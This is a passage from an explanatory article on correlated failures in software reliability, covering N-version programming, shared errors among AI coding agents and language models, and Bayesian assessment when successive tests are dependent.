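If the first program has failed, there is a 70% chance that the input was difficult, which raises the second program's chance of failing from 3% to 15%. Both programs therefore fail on 0.45% of inputs, five times the 0.09% (3% × 3%) expected if their failures were independent.

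In the 27-version experiment, the average pair of programs failed together on 13 inputs per million, compared with 0.4 under independence.

Voting can even increase errors on very difficult inputs. If 60% of programmers get an input wrong, the majority of three programs is wrong 65% of the time.

The formula describes the average pair, so a particular pair may do better or worse. It is also hard to use for predictions because, as *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* notes, engineers can rarely estimate how much difficulty varies. The model is therefore mainly useful for explaining why independence fails.

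### Different methods can do better than independence

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs developed by different methods. Each method has its own difficulty for every input, and the chance that both programs fail becomes

p_A × p_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is negative when inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. Suppose programs written by method B fail on 3.3% of the easy inputs in the example but only 0.3% of the difficult ones. Their overall failure rate is again 3%. A method B program and a program written by the original method would both fail on 0.036% of inputs, well below the 0.09% expected if their failures were independent.

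It is difficult to show that two real methods complement each other this well. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) found no reports of a catastrophic failure caused by software design faults in safety-critical systems that used different versions, such as the Airbus A320. But they considered the evidence too weak to show how much using different versions had helped. Boeing decided against separate software versions for its 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the discussions between software and system engineers that help catch mistakes in the requirements.

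### Shared errors between AI models

AI has made it cheap to write many versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. 27 of these never failed on the million inputs, a much better record than the students'. Shape of Code suggests that the students may have been unusually weak, since later human programmers also had lower failure rates.

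The AI-written programs still failed together more often than they would if their errors were independent. Two or more failed on 429 inputs, compared with an expected 115. Most of the expected 115 comes from one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Among the 13 Pascal programs, fewer than 3 such inputs were expected and there were 419. The most common mistake was to draw a circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them. Using different programming languages made little difference. In 146 pairs of programs in different languages, both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of these pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs.

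Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. More than half of the 387 came from the one very bad program, which the other two could usually outvote. The remaining 47 programs averaged 173 failures, so voting improved on them much less.

AI models also share errors when they answer questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when models were wrong, the more accurate ones tended to agree more often.

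In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, examined how often two models accept the same false claim. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and their errors have a correlation of ρ, this happens with probability

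p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

The study tested 15 models, using simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly.

The formula shows why the gain was so small. If two models each accept 25% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both models will accept the same 13% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 11%, whereas keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering each model's error rate to 20% reduces it to under 10%. A more accurate second model may therefore be a better check than one from a different company.

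### Three assumptions that are easy to confuse

The cases so far have used the word "independent" for three different assumptions.

| Assumption | Example of a violation | Effect on the estimate for the untested part |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent across components | One rushed module contains most of the errors | The range is too narrow, even if the average is right |
| Failures are independent across versions | Two programs mishandle the same difficult inputs | The chance that both are wrong is too low |
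| Results are independent across successive tests | The test inputs all happen to be easy | A run of passes counts for too much, so the estimated failure rate is too low |

Counting copied spreadsheet formulas once and using an effective sample size both correct for dependence across components.

Dependence between versions also makes it less effective to test programs by comparing their outputs. Testers sometimes run two programs on many inputs and treat a result as correct if the outputs agree. In the earlier example with easy and difficult inputs, suppose that the two programs always give the same wrong answer when both fail. The comparison then reveals 85% of each program's failures, rather than the 97% it would reveal if the programs failed independently. Even if engineers fix the cause of every disagreement, the programs will still fail together on 0.45% of inputs, compared with 0.09%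 under independence.

### When one test result affects the next

Successive tests can be related because a failure corrupts the program's memory, or because similar inputs arrive close together. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers took inputs that had made the 27 programs fail, changed them slightly and ran them again. The chance of a second failure ranged from 0% to 99%, depending on the fault.

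Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, studied what such dependence does to a record without failures. In their model, x is the overall probability of failure on demand, and λ is the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. If λ = x, the tests are independent. If λ is higher, failures come in runs. The chance of passing n tests in a row is

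(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)]^(n − 1)

Software with a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 1% chance of passing 4,602 independent tests in a row. The chance rises to 10% if λ is 0.5, and to 63% if λ is 0.9. If λ is 1, every result matches the first, and the chance is 99.9% however many tests there are.

An assessor rarely knows λ, so Salako and Zhao include it in the prior. The assessor assigns one probability to positive dependence between successive results (λ above x), another to negative dependence (λ below x), and the rest to independence. The calculation uses the worst prior that fits these probabilities, as in other forms of conservative Bayesian inference.

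The table uses the formula from their follow-up, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. The assessor wants to show that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000, and is 75% sure before testing that it is at most 1 in 100,000. In the last column, the assessor is instead 75% sure that the software is perfect.

| Tests passed | Confidence if tests are independent | With a 5% doubt that they are positively dependent | With the same doubt, if the software may be perfect |
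|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% | 86% |
| 30,000 | 98% | 90% | 93% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% | 94% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 43% | 94% |

In the third column, passing more tests eventually lowers confidence. The worst prior puts the 5% doubt on software that just misses the target and whose tests either all pass or all fail. Such software has a 99.99% chance of passing every test, however many are run. Good software with a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 has only a 5% chance of passing 300,000 independent tests. After a clean run that long, the assessor should start to suspect that the tests are too easy or that the checking program is missing failures.

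A small doubt about independence can greatly weaken the conclusions drawn from tests. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, software has passed 100,000 tests. If the tests are independent, the assessor can be 99% confident that the software's failure probability is below 4.7 in 100,000. If the assessor allows even a 0.35% chance that the tests are positively dependent, that limit rises to 0.1, about 2,000 times as high.

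In other cases the loss is small. Doubts about negative dependence hardly matter, because software that alternates between passes and failures would not produce a long clean run. When Salako and Zhao tried three beta priors with a 5% doubt in each direction, confidence at first stayed close to the figure for independent tests, and it did so longest under the prior with the highest initial confidence in the target. A reasonable chance that the software is perfect also prevents the collapse, as the last column shows.

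A record with a few failures can eventually give more confidence than one with none. If the results were perfectly dependent, the software would pass every test or fail every test, so a mixture of passes and failures rules out perfect dependence. Later passes then count as evidence again, and confidence can approach 100%. This takes many more tests, and each further failure increases the number needed. If the assessor began with a strong belief in positive dependence, a few isolated failures can instead keep the worst-case confidence at zero permanently.

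These results assume that λ could be as high as 1. If the assessor in the table could show that λ is at most 0.5, so that failures come in runs of two on average, the worst-case confidence after 100,000 passes would be 99.9% instead of 85%. The assessor therefore has good reason to find out how strong the dependence could be before running another 200,000 tests.

### Reducing and measuring dependence

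For components, the simplest remedy is to spread a random sample over as many modules as possible. In the earlier example with an intracluster correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size rises from 53 to about 91 if two components are tested from each of 50 modules instead of ten components from each of ten modules.

Analysts should also give each module its own error rate, as in a hierarchical model. Suppose the average rate is 3%, the correlation between errors in the same module is 0.1, and an untested module has 20 components. The expected number of errors is 0.6 whether or not the rate varies between modules. But the chance of five or more errors rises from about 1 in 4,000 if every module has the same rate to about 1 in 40 if the rates vary. A manager budgeting for the worst modules needs the second figure.

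Testers can check for clustering by comparing the spread of errors across modules with what chance would produce. If they test 100 components from ten modules and find 10 errors, all in three of the modules, the probability of this happening by chance is about 1 in 5,000. With only 2 errors, the check is almost useless, because both would fall in the same module by chance 9% of the time.

For successive tests, the equivalent check is to count how often one failure immediately follows another. If no test has failed, there is nothing to count, so the developers of protection software have to rely on system resets and realistic inputs, as at Sizewell B. They can also plant known faults to make sure that the checking program detects failures.

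Engineers should measure how often separate versions of a program fail together instead of multiplying their failure rates, but this becomes impractical when the required failure probability is extremely low. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at that level. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 uses and their failures are independent, they will fail together about once in 10 billion uses, and testers would need tens of billions of tests to confirm that rate.
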